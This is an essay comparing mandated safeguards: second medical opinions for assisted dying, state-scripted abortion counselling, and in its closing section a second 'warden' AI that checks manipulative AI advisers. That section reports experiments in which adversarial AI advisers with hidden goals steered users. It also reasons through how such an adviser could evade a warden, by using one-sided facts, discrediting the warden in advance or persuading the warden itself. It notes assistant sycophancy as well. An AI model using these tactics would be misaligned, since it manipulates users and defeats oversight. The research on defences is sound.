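4. After another 14 days, or 48 hours if death was likely within a month, the patient could sign a final declaration. The coordinating doctor would check the main conditions again.

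The panel could take other decisions by majority, but it would have to refuse a certificate if any member abstained or voted against granting one. The patient could then ask for reconsideration, but only on the ground that the panel had made an error of law, behaved irrationally or followed an unfair procedure. The clause gave no such right to a relative who believed the panel had missed coercion when it granted a certificate.

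If the independent doctor refused, the coordinating doctor could refer the patient to one other doctor. The new doctor would receive the refusal and its reasons, and would have to explain any disagreement in writing. Both reports would go to later decision-makers, including the panel. This second try is sensible because it lets a patient get past one mistaken or unusually strict doctor without hiding the refusal. But the limit of one other doctor applied to "a particular first declaration", so it seems a patient could start again with a new one.

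The bill was less strict about keeping the doctors' evidence separate. A doctor who doubted the prognosis had to consult a specialist, but the independent doctor could rely on the opinion the coordinating doctor had obtained. If that specialist was wrong, both doctors could repeat the mistake. The panel had no specialist in the patient's disease to catch the mistake, although it could ask one for a report.

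The bill has failed twice. *Why assisted dying bill is returning to Parliament* (Macdonald, 2026) recounts that the first version ran out of time in the House of Lords after a group of peers tabled hundreds of amendments. The Labour MP Lauren Edwards then brought the bill back, with a new text dated 16 July 2026 (UK Parliament, *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill publications*, 2026). On 11 September the Commons rejected it by 286 votes to 270 at second reading, the first main debate on a bill. *UK lawmakers vote down bill to allow assisted dying* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the rejected bill as almost identical to the one that had passed the Commons by 23 votes the year before.

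Assisted dying therefore remains illegal in England and Wales, and none of these safeguards is in force. In *Assisted dying's journey through Parliament comes to a halt*, Mullock (2026) notes that 37 Labour MPs who had supported the bill in June 2025 did not vote for it this time. She thinks any future bill should settle in advance who would provide the service and how it would fit into existing care, instead of leaving much of this to ministers.

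### What review committees have found

The Dutch committees received 10,341 reports of euthanasia in 2025. The Dutch health ministry put that at 5.97 per cent of all deaths in the country (Ministerie van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport, 2026). The committees found that the doctor had broken the rules in seven cases, or about one in 1,500.

Few of the failures concerned the second opinion. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Jaarverslag 2025* (annual report) lists one case in which the first doctor was present at the consultation and one in which no independent psychiatrist had been consulted. The other five concerned how doctors gave the drugs. The committees' *Annual report 2022* shows that they faulted the consultation of an independent doctor in six of 8,720 cases. In 2023 they listed one such case, out of roughly 9,000.

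The committees rarely find a breach, but that is weaker evidence of good work by consultants than it may appear. In 2025 a legally trained secretary sorted 95.29 per cent of the reports as raising no questions. A doctor, a lawyer and an ethicist still read each of those files, but discussed them at a meeting only if one of them had doubts. Committees called in the doctor, and occasionally the consultant, to answer questions in person in only 23 cases. If a consultant missed family pressure and wrote a tidy report, the committee would probably miss the pressure too.

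The committees also judge the doctor who carried out the euthanasia, not the consultant. Until 2026 their guidance said that they would contact a SCEN doctor who had written a poor report, but they now raise the problem with the first doctor. Before the euthanasia, the first doctor is supposed to spot such defects and ask the consultant to correct them. The guidance gives the example of a report that says the patient's suffering is not yet unbearable but concludes that the case meets every condition. Making the first doctor responsible for getting such a report corrected is odd, because that doctor wants it to be favourable. The committees do meet KNMG and SCEN once a year to discuss the quality of consultations in general.

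An academic review of 33 Dutch cases offers similar evidence. In 22 of them, the doctor had failed only the procedural conditions, those on medical care and consultation, according to BioEdge (2026), a bioethics news site. The researchers called the Dutch review system "trust-based" because it concentrates on whether doctors were thorough and professional. This focus is partly unavoidable, because a committee can establish whether a consultant visited but cannot re-examine the suffering of a patient who has died.

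Figures from the Dutch review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) cannot show how often consultants disagree with the first doctor or how SCEN consultations end. Doctors report only euthanasia they have carried out, so the committees do not hear of requests that ended with a consultant's refusal. The committees give no figure for requests that doctors did not grant, but suggest that these may outnumber the requests granted.

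Even with a full count of negative opinions, researchers who treated each one as a disagreement would overstate how often consultants thought the first doctor was wrong. Consultants regularly visit before the patient's suffering has become unbearable, so they must conclude that the case does not yet meet the conditions. A few weeks later, a phone call between the two doctors may be enough to update the opinion.

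Canada publishes more about requests that did not lead to an assisted death. Health Canada counted 22,535 requests in its figures for 2024. Of these patients, 16,499 had an assisted death, 4,017 died of something else first, 692 withdrew and assessors found 1,327 ineligible. The ineligibility rate of 5.9 per cent covers the whole process and does not measure how often a second assessor overruled a first. Oregon's annual reports count prescriptions, so they omit patients whom the consulting physician turned down.

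### Why a low refusal rate is ambiguous

If second doctors hardly ever refuse, supporters of a law can say that first doctors refer only people who qualify, while critics can say that second doctors approve everyone without proper scrutiny. The refusal rate cannot settle which side is right, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 people ask for an assisted death and 700 of them meet the legal conditions.

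| | Careful first doctors | Deferential second doctors | Hand-picked second doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients referred | 714 | 900 | 900 |
| Referred without meeting the conditions | 14 | 200 | 200 |
| Refused by the second doctor | 14 | 18 | 18 |
| Refusal rate | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Approved without meeting the conditions | 0 | 182 | 182 |

The refusal rate is 2 per cent in all three columns. In the first column, the safeguard works very well, possibly because first doctors know that someone will check their judgement. In the second column, the doctors giving the second opinion have doubts but are reluctant to contradict a colleague who has known the patient for years. In the third, the second doctors say what they think, but the first doctors have learned which colleagues are likely to agree with them.

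A doctor can hand-pick the second doctor without acting in bad faith. After a long argument with a strict colleague, a doctor may call a more lenient one next time. Repeat requests can have the same effect if one doctor refuses a patient, the next approves, and only the approval enters the statistics.

Random assignment would help separate these explanations. If refusals rose from 2 to 20 per cent once second doctors were assigned from a roster, first doctors had probably been choosing agreeable colleagues. If the rate stayed at 2 per cent, that would count against hand-picking but not rule out deference, because a randomly chosen doctor can also be reluctant to contradict a colleague. To test for deference, researchers could have second doctors record their conclusions before learning the first doctor's, or ask another doctor to reassess a sample of patients without seeing either opinion.

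Researchers would also need to follow each patient from the first request, including those the first doctor turned away, and to know which doctors worked together. Victoria's Act comes closest to allowing this because practitioners must send the review board a report on every formal assessment, whatever its result. The English bill would at least have preserved the conflicting reports when a patient saw a second independent doctor. The Dutch requirement to hand over every consultant's report is less useful because it applies only if the patient dies by euthanasia.

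As with surgery, a high refusal rate would not prove that the safeguard was working either, because some second doctors might misread the law or object to assisted dying itself.

### Protection and delay

Opponents of the English bill doubted that its checks would protect vulnerable people from coercion. The Royal College of Psychiatrists thought the bill left "too many unanswered questions" about safeguarding people with mental illness. Zubir Ahmed, an MP and cancer surgeon, told the Commons that when he has to predict whether someone has six months to live, "I am as often wrong as I am right", according to Associated Press.

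Taken literally, this means a second prediction of the same quality would halve approvals without making them more accurate. Some peers had tried to deal with this by asking for better predictors. An amendment from Baroness Lawlor, among the Lords amendments published by UK Parliament, would have required two hospital specialists with experience of the illness to put the chance of death within six months at 80 per cent. That might have prevented some mistakes, but patients would have had to find two such specialists while dying.

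Egan (2025) argues in *Fatally Flawed Experiments*, a paper opposing assisted dying, that no existing system rules out wrongful deaths and that many seem designed to publish too little to show how often things go wrong. The complaint about data is fair for second opinions, although the Dutch committees publish a good deal about the deaths they review. No medical safeguard could rule out every wrongful death. But it is easy to see why opponents insist on that standard here, since a person who has died cannot be compensated, as someone can be for a pension adviser's mistake.

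Supporters of assisted dying first point to how waiting harms patients. Nugent (2026), in *UK End of Life Bill*, describes how his wife Anne, who was dying of cancer, prepared to take her own life if she needed to. Once she had a plan, her quality of life "soared", and she eventually died naturally. If other patients feel the same, a slow or uncertain approval process harms even those who would never take the lethal drug. Nugent backed the bill, including its requirement for two doctors and a panel, so he was not arguing against checks.

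The bill's two reflection periods would have taken about three weeks, or nine days for someone close to death. Appointments and the panel would have added to that. Doctors could also have refused to take part, so a patient in an area with few willing doctors might have struggled to find one, let alone a second from outside the first doctor's practice and team. A stricter test of independence leaves fewer eligible doctors, which matters most in small towns and for rare diseases.

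In Canada in 2024, about 18 per cent of the people who had asked for an assisted death died of something else first. Delay will have prevented some of them from having the death they wanted, but others asked very late or, like Anne Nugent, wanted the option without necessarily intending to use it.

Mullock raises the concern that people may ask to die because they cannot get good palliative care, or because inadequate social care makes them fear becoming a burden. More assessors would not resolve this. A second doctor could truthfully certify that such a patient understands the decision and that nobody has pressured them into it. She could also explain what a hospice offers, as the bill would have required, but she could not provide a bed if the hospice was full.

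## Counselling scripted by the state before an abortion

Germany's Criminal Code directs counsellors to encourage a woman considering an abortion to continue the pregnancy, whereas the second doctor in an assisted dying case is not instructed to steer the patient either way. Many American states specify what a doctor must tell a woman before an abortion, partly to encourage her to continue the pregnancy. How these conversations work is a separate question from whether abortion is right, and it matters for every kind of mandated advice, because whoever writes the adviser's instructions can use the adviser to persuade.

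### The German certificate

Abortion is a criminal offence in Germany, but a woman and her doctor can avoid punishment in the first twelve weeks after conception if she has counselling first. Lewik's *Counselling of the pregnant woman in a situation of emergency or conflict* translates the section of the Criminal Code that states the aim of the counselling. The statute on pregnancy counselling, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Gesetz zur Vermeidung und Bewältigung von Schwangerschaftskonflikten* (1992), gives the details.

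1. The woman goes to a counselling centre recognised by the state. It must see her promptly and free of charge, and she can stay anonymous to the counsellor.
2. The counsellor expects her to explain why she is considering an abortion, but may not force her to talk.
3. The counsellor gives her any medical, social and legal information she needs, and describes the help available, especially help that would make it easier to have the child. This includes an offer to help her find housing or childcare or continue her education.
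4. The centre gives her a dated certificate that the counselling took place. The counsellor can ask her to come back for another session first, but may not withhold the certificate if the delay could take her past the twelve-week limit.
5. At least three days after the counselling, a doctor can perform the abortion. That doctor may not have been her counsellor.

The Bundesverfassungsgericht (1993), Germany's constitutional court, laid the foundations of this system when it struck down a law that made early abortions lawful after counselling. It held that the state must protect fetal life, even against the mother. Parliament could stop punishing early abortions only if it replaced punishment with something effective, and the judges accepted that counselling might be effective if it won the woman over as an ally. The counsellor has no veto because the judges thought a woman would be less open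 if someone was going to rule on whether her reasons were good enough.

The court also limited how counsellors may persuade. It thought that manipulating a woman or trying to make her feel guilty would fail because she would stop listening. But it also rejected neutral counselling, because that would leave her alone with her conflict. The counselling statute therefore requires counsellors to leave the outcome open and to encourage without lecturing, while declaring that the counselling serves to protect unborn life. This means the counsellor is supposed to hope for a particular answer before hearing the woman's circumstances, whereas a solicitor may advise a wife against guaranteeing her husband's debts only after looking at the loan.

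The rest of the law reinforces the counsellor's message. An abortion after counselling goes unpunished but remains unlawful, and the judges thought that treating it as lawful would undermine what counsellors tell women about the fetus's right to life. Statutory health insurance pays for such an abortion only if the woman is in financial need, according to tuenews' *Abortion in Germany* (2026).

The statute bars counselling centres from having links that could give them a financial interest in abortions. It has no matching rule for links with organisations that oppose abortion, but it requires the German states to offer a choice of centres with different outlooks. The AfD, a right-wing party, has proposed barring the family planning association pro familia from giving this counselling, in a motion that was on the German parliament's agenda for 9 July 2026 (Hausding, 2026, *Antrag zur Schwangerschaftskonfliktberatung*).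 Excluding a large provider could change what women hear even if counsellors' instructions stayed the same.

The counselling requirement and the three-day wait were still in force in June 2026, according to Christian Daily International's *Moves to decriminalize abortion in Germany decried by evangelical alliance leader*. A government-appointed commission had recommended decriminalising abortion in 2024. A bill that a parliamentary committee examined in February 2025 would have kept the counselling but abolished the wait.

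### Does German counselling change decisions?

The most detailed German evidence comes from ELSA, a government-funded study of unwanted pregnancies that ran from 2020 to 2024. Its researchers surveyed 594 women who had ended an unwanted pregnancy and 572 who had carried one to term. They reported the results to the committee in Torenz, *Stellungnahme zur öffentlichen Anhörung des Rechtsausschusses des Deutschen Bundestages*. Counselling had no influence on the decision in more than 80 per cent of the pregnancies that ended in abortion and more than 90 per cent of those carried to term. They found no indication that compulsory counselling leads more women to continue a pregnancy.

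The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Only 12 per cent of the women who gave birth had been to pregnancy conflict counselling, so it could not have influenced the other 88 per cent. About 4 per cent of all the women who gave birth, or roughly 23 of 572, said the counselling or the wait had contributed to their decision. About 69 had been counselled, so if all 23 were among them, a third of the counselled women who gave birth said the requirement had contributed. But these numbers are small, and three-quarters of the counselled women had been at least leaning towards having the child anyway.

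A survey of women who had abortions can't show what share of women changed their minds because of the counselling, since it leaves out anyone persuaded to continue the pregnancy. To measure that share, researchers would have to follow women from before the counselling until after the decision, alongside a comparison group.

Nearly half of the women who had abortions found the three-day wait distressing. More than half had expected to have to justify themselves to the counsellor, and nearly a third had feared that the counsellor would try to talk them into having the child. In *Erfahrungen und Lebenslagen ungewollt Schwangerer*, Hahn, Knittel and colleagues recommend abolishing mandatory counselling because many women do not need it. They report that 92.4 per cent of the women who had an abortion had no doubt, looking back, that they had made the right decision.

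donum vitae (2025), a Christian-inspired association that runs counselling centres, objects that only about a quarter of the women in the abortion sample came from a random draw of addresses. The researchers had recruited the rest through clinics, counselling centres and the internet, although the sample closely resembled the official statistics on age, region and other characteristics. The association's own surveys covered 1,700 clients in two German states. In both, 94 per cent found the counselling helpful, and at least 40 per cent would not have come if it had been voluntary.

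If those figures are right, even most of the reluctant clients found the session helpful. Suppose 40 of every 100 clients came only because they had to, and all six who did not find it helpful were among them. The other 34, or 85 per cent of the reluctant clients, would still have found it helpful. But clients may rate a service generously when its provider asks, and a woman can value the conversation without changing her decision. A separate client survey by donum vitae Bayern found that nearly two-thirds had received direct help in deciding. That is harder to reconcile with ELSA, though the help may have made some women surer of a decision they had already made.

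### What Pennsylvania requires doctors to tell women

American scripts are more specific. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance from Akron, Ohio, partly because it made doctors give women information designed to dissuade them from having an abortion. The court changed course in *Planned Parenthood of Southeastern Pa. v. Casey* (1992). In a joint opinion that set the new standard, three justices wrote that a state may try to persuade a woman to choose childbirth if the information is "truthful and not misleading" and the law does not put a substantial obstacle in her way. The court upheld Pennsylvania's required disclosures and 24-hour wait, but struck down a rule that a wife must notify her husband.

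Except in a medical emergency, Pennsylvania's law required the following at least 24 hours before an abortion.

| What the woman learns | How she learns it |
|---|---|
| The nature of the procedure | A doctor tells her |
| The health risks of abortion and of childbirth | A doctor tells her |
| The "probable gestational age of the unborn child" | A doctor tells her |
| A description of the fetus | State booklet, if she wants it |
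| Medical assistance for childbirth, and child support from the father | State booklet, if she wants it |
| Agencies that offer adoption and other alternatives to abortion | State booklet, if she wants it |

The doctor's part resembles an ordinary consent conversation before surgery and covers the risks of both choices. The phrase "unborn child" expresses a view, but a doctor can give the number of weeks of pregnancy accurately whichever term the law uses. According to the encyclopedia entry *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the disclosures also had to be "objective, non-judgmental" and scientifically accurate.

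The booklet is more one-sided. Apart from the description of the fetus, its required contents all concern help with having the child or placing it for adoption. This information could change the decision of a woman who wants the baby but fears she cannot afford it, but it would not help a woman who has chosen an abortion and cannot pay for it. The joint opinion allowed the state to favour one choice in this way, provided that what the booklet says is true. The woman can refuse to read it, but must certify in writing that someone told her it was available.

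Some states go further and dictate a sentence. Curhan quotes one in *Counseling and Waiting Period Requirements for Abortion*: "Abortion shall terminate the life of a whole, separate, unique, living human being." North Dakota requires it in speech and Oklahoma in writing. An embryo is alive and genetically distinct from the mother, so a biologist could defend part of the sentence. But many people will hear "human being" as a claim about moral status, which supporters of the law consider obvious, opponents reject, and no medical test can settle. A German counsellor who tells a woman that the fetus has its own right to life is making a more defensible statement, because it accurately describes German constitutional law, whether or not one agrees with that law.

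### South Dakota's pregnancy help centres

South Dakota requires a woman to have counselling at a pregnancy help centre as well as at the clinic. Curhan, writing for the Guttmacher Institute, a research organisation that supports abortion rights, describes these centres as opposed to abortion. The state does not have to write every argument itself, because it has chosen an adviser whose views it can predict. The woman also meets an advocate for one side in person, who may be harder to ignore than a booklet.

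A defender could reply that a woman should hear from someone who, unlike the clinic, does not earn money from abortions. But a state that sends every woman to organisations with the same view replaces one possible bias with another. Germany addresses the defender's concern by keeping counselling centres financially separate from clinics and giving women a choice of centres.

Hardly anyone now has to make this visit, because South Dakota bans abortion with few exceptions. The Supreme Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson* (Lumen Learning, *Planned Parenthood of Southeastern Pa. v. Casey*). "Trigger laws", which states had prepared in advance, came into effect when the court overturned the constitutional right to abortion (Deal, 2026, *State Laws Restricting or Prohibiting Abortion*).

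In February 2026, Curhan counted 24 states with compulsory counselling, 22 of which also had a waiting period. In the 13 with total bans, the counselling rules apply only to abortions that fall under an exception, and the authorities generally do not enforce them. That leaves 11 states, including Pennsylvania, where the rules routinely affect women. Nine of these impose a wait of 24 or 72 hours. KFF's *Mandatory Waiting Periods for Women Seeking Abortions* (2025) counted ten states with a wait in December 2025, including Arizona, which is not on Curhan's list.

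### Informed choice or pressure?

Defenders say these laws let a woman consider all the facts before making a decision she cannot reverse. *Waiting Periods* (2018), a fact sheet in favour of them, describes the wait as time to reflect and get advice, and as a way to save children's lives. The *Casey* opinion argued that information reduces the risk of a woman discovering too late that she had not fully understood her decision. Reinhardt Schink, who leads Germany's Evangelical Alliance, told Christian Daily International that many women decide on abortion under pressure from partners or because of money. A private conversation with a counsellor could help some of them, whatever the counsellor's own view.

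The other main defence rests on the state's interest in fetal life rather than the woman's own interests. If that interest is legitimate, the state may try to persuade women not to have an abortion, just as it discourages other lawful conduct. This doesn't justify false statements, and both the German and the American judges limited how the state could make its case.

Critics reply that doctors must already obtain informed consent before any treatment, so the extra material often serves to discourage women rather than inform them. Curhan reports that some states' materials contain misinformation about breast cancer or future fertility, and that eight states require providers to give misinformation about medication abortion. Six of those eight have total bans, and the other two are Nebraska and Utah. Because the Guttmacher Institute has a position in this debate, its classification carries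 less weight than a sentence-by-sentence check by specialists from both sides would. Specialists could check claims about cancer risk this way, but not claims about moral status.

The critics' other main objection is delay. Freiburger responds in *Guttmacher study*, an article for an anti-abortion group, by citing a survey of 8,000 women who had abortions in 2014. More than 75 per cent of them had the abortion within a week of first calling for an appointment. This is evidence that long delays were not typical among women who had abortions. The survey included only these women, so it doesn't measure how many others gave up.

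### The effect of showing an ultrasound image

Since July 2013, clinics in Wisconsin have had to place the ultrasound screen in the woman's line of sight and describe the image, including the heartbeat and any visible parts of the fetus, though she may look away. The state already required a 24-hour wait and two visits, so comparing the years before and after the change largely separates the effect of this part of the script from that of the extra trip.

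In *Evaluating the impact of a mandatory pre-abortion ultrasound viewing law*, Upadhyay, Kimport and colleagues (2017) examined 5,342 patient charts from one Milwaukee clinic. The share of eligible women who continued their pregnancies rose from 8.7 per cent in the year before the law to 11.2 per cent in the year after. After adjustment for other differences between the two groups, the law raised the odds of continuing by 23 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1 to 50 per cent). From a starting rate of 8.7 per cent, that means about 18 more continued pregnancies per 1,000 women, though the data are compatible with anything from about 1 to 38.

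Even this modest estimate is uncertain. The researchers counted a woman as continuing her pregnancy if she did not return to the clinic, although she might have had an abortion elsewhere. When they allowed for trends over time, they found no significant effect, though the sample may have been too small to detect one. However, the rise in viewing statistically accounted for the link between the law and continued pregnancies, as one would expect if the image itself had persuaded some women.

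Those women were probably unsure to begin with. The odds of continuing the pregnancy were about six times as high among women whom the clinic had not recorded as certain of their decision. Of 23 women interviewed, 19 had looked at the image, and two, who both already had doubts, said it had helped them decide to continue.

Voluntary viewing had less effect. Upadhyay and colleagues describe an earlier study of more than 15,000 visits to clinics that let women choose whether to see the ultrasound. Women looked in 43 per cent of the visits, and 98.4 per cent of those who looked went on to have the abortion. Among the few who were very unsure, those who looked were slightly more likely to continue the pregnancy, but they may have looked because they wanted a reason to continue it. The Wisconsin law reduces this selection problem because it required clinics to display the ultrasound to every woman.

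### Information or an extra journey?

Like the mortgage counselling in Chicago, compulsory counselling before an abortion can deter people because it is a burden to attend. Suppose 30 of every 1,000 women seeking an abortion do not go through with it when there is no counselling requirement. That number rises to 35 if they receive the state's information by telephone, and to 80 if they must travel to the clinic to hear it. The information then accounts for five of the 50 extra cases and the journey for 45. Someone who compared only the first and last figures could wrongly attribute all 50 to the information.

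In the Wisconsin study, cost seemed to matter more than ultrasound images. Women who had to pay the full price themselves had about five times the odds of continuing the pregnancy, a much larger difference than the one associated with the ultrasound law. Cost may not explain the whole difference, because women less committed to having an abortion may also have been less likely to seek financial help.

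*Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access* reports interviews in Utah that show more clearly how the burden arises. Women commonly said they had not known about the state's 72-hour wait until they called the clinic. One, who was pregnant after a rape, learned that a shortage of appointments would stretch the wait to a couple of weeks, and found a clinic in Nevada that could see her within 48 hours. Another drove five hours from Idaho to Salt Lake City, although an Idaho clinic was only two hours away, because Utah let her attend the information visit by video and Idaho would have required more appointments. She accepted the state's information readily enough but made the longer drive to avoid another visit.

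Interviews cannot establish how common these experiences are. Joyce and colleagues reviewed the earlier research in the Guttmacher Institute's *The Impact of State Mandatory Counseling and Waiting Period Laws on Abortion* (2009). One of them, Lawrence Finer, argued that two-visit rules burden disadvantaged women most. This is plausible because a second trip costs more for someone who has no car or loses a day's pay. Utah is now among the 13 states that require in-person counselling, according to Curhan. Pennsylvania is not, so it can deliver its message without requiring a second trip.

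### Four questions for any script

The abortion laws suggest four questions that would apply to any compulsory script, including a company's instructions to an AI adviser. The table applies them to the two main abortion models and to the "core minimum" of advice that English solicitors must give a wife before she guarantees her husband's debts.

| Question | German counselling | Pennsylvania's disclosures | English guarantee advice |
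|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote it, and with what aim? | Parliament, under a constitutional duty to protect fetal life | The state legislature, which may favour childbirth | Judges, who wanted to protect wives and keep lending possible |
| Are its claims accurate? | Depends on the counsellor, whose centre the state reviews | The law requires accuracy | Depends on the solicitor and the bank's figures |
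| Does it present each option? | Yes, but counsellors must encourage one | Risks of both, but practical help mainly for one | The solicitor must say that she can refuse |
| May the adviser depart from it? | Yes in wording, no in aim | Can add to it, but can omit things only in narrow circumstances | Yes, and can advise against signing |

A woman may take a doctor's words as medical judgement when legislators wrote them. That would make it harder for her to decide how much to trust them. The state could reduce this problem by having the doctor say which statements the law requires.

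A script must be accurate, but accuracy is not enough. Suppose an employer that wants to shrink its pension scheme could write the script for members' compulsory advice. It could give the correct transfer value and truthfully explain that a member's family would inherit whatever is left of the transferred money. A member might still give up her pension without learning how much guaranteed income she was losing. A reviewer would therefore have to check the script for omissions as well as errors, and compare how much practical help it offers with each choice.

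An adviser also needs some freedom to respond to the individual. Arkansas, Indiana and Louisiana waive the compulsory statement about the father's financial support if the pregnancy resulted from rape. Their legislators foresaw one case in which the script would be cruel or useless, but they cannot foresee every such case. However, an adviser who dislikes the law may use the same freedom to skip the useful parts. Germany lets counsellors choose their own words but requires them to keep an anonymous record of each session. The authorities review each centre at least every three years and can inspect these records.

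## A second AI to check a persuasive AI

Solicitors, counsellors and doctors give nearly all mandated advice today, and they usually see a client only once. A persuasive AI can talk to her at any time and answer each doubt within seconds. Some researchers therefore propose a second AI that would follow the same conversation and advise her privately. In a 2026 experiment, a second AI more than halved the success rate of a dishonest AI adviser, but the dishonest adviser's instructions did not mention that it was being watched.

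### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems against people with a record of persuading others. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something non-political.

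| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them and could win £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It did not clearly improve their results.

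The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Groups of persuaders who made more checkable factual claims also changed more minds, and the accuracy of the claims mattered little. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up.

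Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That fading would not help someone who signed a mortgage on the day of the conversation, but it suggests that a long enough wait could undo some persuasion. The researchers did not measure what remained after a few days or weeks, the length of most legal waiting periods.

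The AI was also better at getting people to donate. After a text conversation, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising funds for the charity.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that models from several companies were persuasive. They tested seven models on political questions in two experiments with 19,145 people. In one, four chatbots argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that state residents pay. The chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, though Grok still beat the video. The comparison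 with the video favours the chatbots, because the video lasted a minute at most and the typical conversation lasted seven turns.

An AI that gives advice without trying to persuade may influence people much less than one that tries to. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, asked people how they would split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. People who discussed it with ChatGPT rated their adviser more rational, trustworthy and convincing than people who discussed it with another participant, but their decisions did not differ significantly. The average gift was £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice. People's opinion of an adviser is evidently a poor measure of how much it influenced them. The researchers had not told ChatGPT to argue for any particular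 amount, whereas the AI that raised money for Save the Children had instructions to persuade.

### An AI on the user's side

The research organisation Forethought has described two kinds of personal AI that could help someone facing a skilled persuader. Its rough research note *Design Sketches* (2026) calls one of them "deep briefing". For example, before signing a guarantee, a woman could ask the AI to read the loan documents and her emails, work out what each party stands to gain, and look at how similar deals turned out. The AI would then set out her options and how confident it was about each point.

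The other is a "guardian angel", which constantly watches the user's messages and documents for signs that she is about to do something she may regret. Depending on how serious the risk looks, it could stay silent, show a small visual cue, ask a question or give an explicit warning. If she agreed beforehand, it could also alert someone she trusts.

Forethought expects people to tolerate such a system only if it is highly reliable, because false alarms are annoying. It also expects many people not to seek one out, and it says the people with the most to gain from a related coaching tool may be the least likely to use it. That is an argument for making some version compulsory, although Forethought wants users to trust and choose these tools. A legislature could, for instance, require a company that sells investments through an AI to let the customer's own AI follow the conversation.

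The writer Gwern Branwen uses "guardian angel" for something more personal, a model that imitates its user and shares her values and goals. Such a model might be loyal, but if its user already wants a deal, it may recommend the deal. A faithful copy of Mrs Gill, who was enthusiastic about the garage her husband was buying, might have encouraged her. People also have conflicting wishes. A gambler may want both better odds and help to stop, and the model would have to choose which wish to serve.

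Even an ordinary assistant may agree with its user too readily. Maier and colleagues found that ChatGPT affirmed the user's plan in 87 per cent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 per cent. When the researchers asked ChatGPT how it would divide the £97, it gave everything to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to users averaged £36.70. A second AI with this habit would do little to help someone a persuader had already won over.

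### The warden experiment

In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second AI, which they call a warden, whose only job was to look for manipulation. After each message from an AI adviser, and before the user replied, the warden read the conversation so far and either stayed silent or sent the user a short private note with a reason and a suggested action. It could not block or change the adviser's messages.

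The 120 participants each made four decisions with an AI adviser. The adviser was honest in two of them, chosen at random, and adversarial in the other two, meaning it had a hidden goal. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions, and the others had none.

| Decision | What the adversarial adviser wanted | Fall in its success with a warden |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 points |
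| What files to share with a coding assistant | Access to the user's whole home directory | 39 points |
| Which strategy to present to a board | The bold plan, although the data favoured the safe one | 38 points |
| Which of three funds to invest in | A worse fund with a high fee for the broker | 45 points |

Overall, the adversarial adviser succeeded in 65.4 per cent of cases without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one. The fall was statistically significant for three of the four decisions, but not for the hiring decision.

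The notes were often specific. One told a participant to stick to a correct calculation of the average return, because the adviser kept playing it down. Another pointed out that a website project did not need access to all of someone's personal files.

The warden also interfered with good advice. When the adviser was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring task, the warden mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' weaknesses for steering. In the investment task, it treated an honest adviser's emphasis on average returns as suspicious and reinforced some people's worries about the worst case. The harm was less clear in the file task, where participants usually offered only the files the assistant needed instead of the whole folder.

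Wachowiak and colleagues deliberately chose a weaker model for the warden than for the adviser. The warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash and the adviser was the newer Gemini 3 Flash, both made by Google. If this works more generally, people could get some protection from the most powerful AI available by using a weaker one.

The researchers also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which an AI played the user. In the main comparison, a warden reduced the adversary's success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent. A warden no more capable than the simulated user reduced it to 13.5 per cent, and one as capable as the adversary reduced it to 10.8 per cent. The adversary succeeded 23 percentage points less often when the warden could explain its concerns than when it could send only a fixed warning. Telling the simulated user to be sceptical worked fairly well, but several wardens worked better.

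These simulations are more useful for comparing wardens than for predicting how people will behave. Simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than the human participants did. The warden also reduced honest advisers' success more in the simulations, by 14.8 points.

### A persuader that could plan around the warden

The adversarial adviser could not see the warden's notes, and the instructions Wachowiak and colleagues published for it do not mention a warden. It could respond when a participant pushed back, but it had no information to help it prepare for a second AI. The experiment therefore shows how well a warden works against a persuader that has not adapted to it.

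A persuader that knew about the warden could avoid the behaviour it looks for. The warden's instructions list signs such as false urgency, guilt, impersonating an authority, and pressure that grows when the user resists. A persuader could drop all of these and present many accurate but one-sided facts. This is close to the method that worked so well for the AI in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, and the warden might find nothing to report.

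The persuader could also turn the user against the warden in advance. Suppose the adviser writes that her security software will probably flag the investment, as it does most investments that carry any risk. The warning would then confirm the adviser's prediction. Another weakness is that the warden reads everything the persuader writes, so the persuader can try to persuade it as well.

A persuader that expects a warden could instead become more honest, much as surgeons may be more careful when they expect their decisions to be reviewed (the sentinel effect). This seems most likely if a company could lose its licence when wardens report its AI. To find out which effect is larger, researchers could tell the adversary about the warden, let it practise against the warden many times, and then repeat the experiment with people.

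### When a warden does more good than harm

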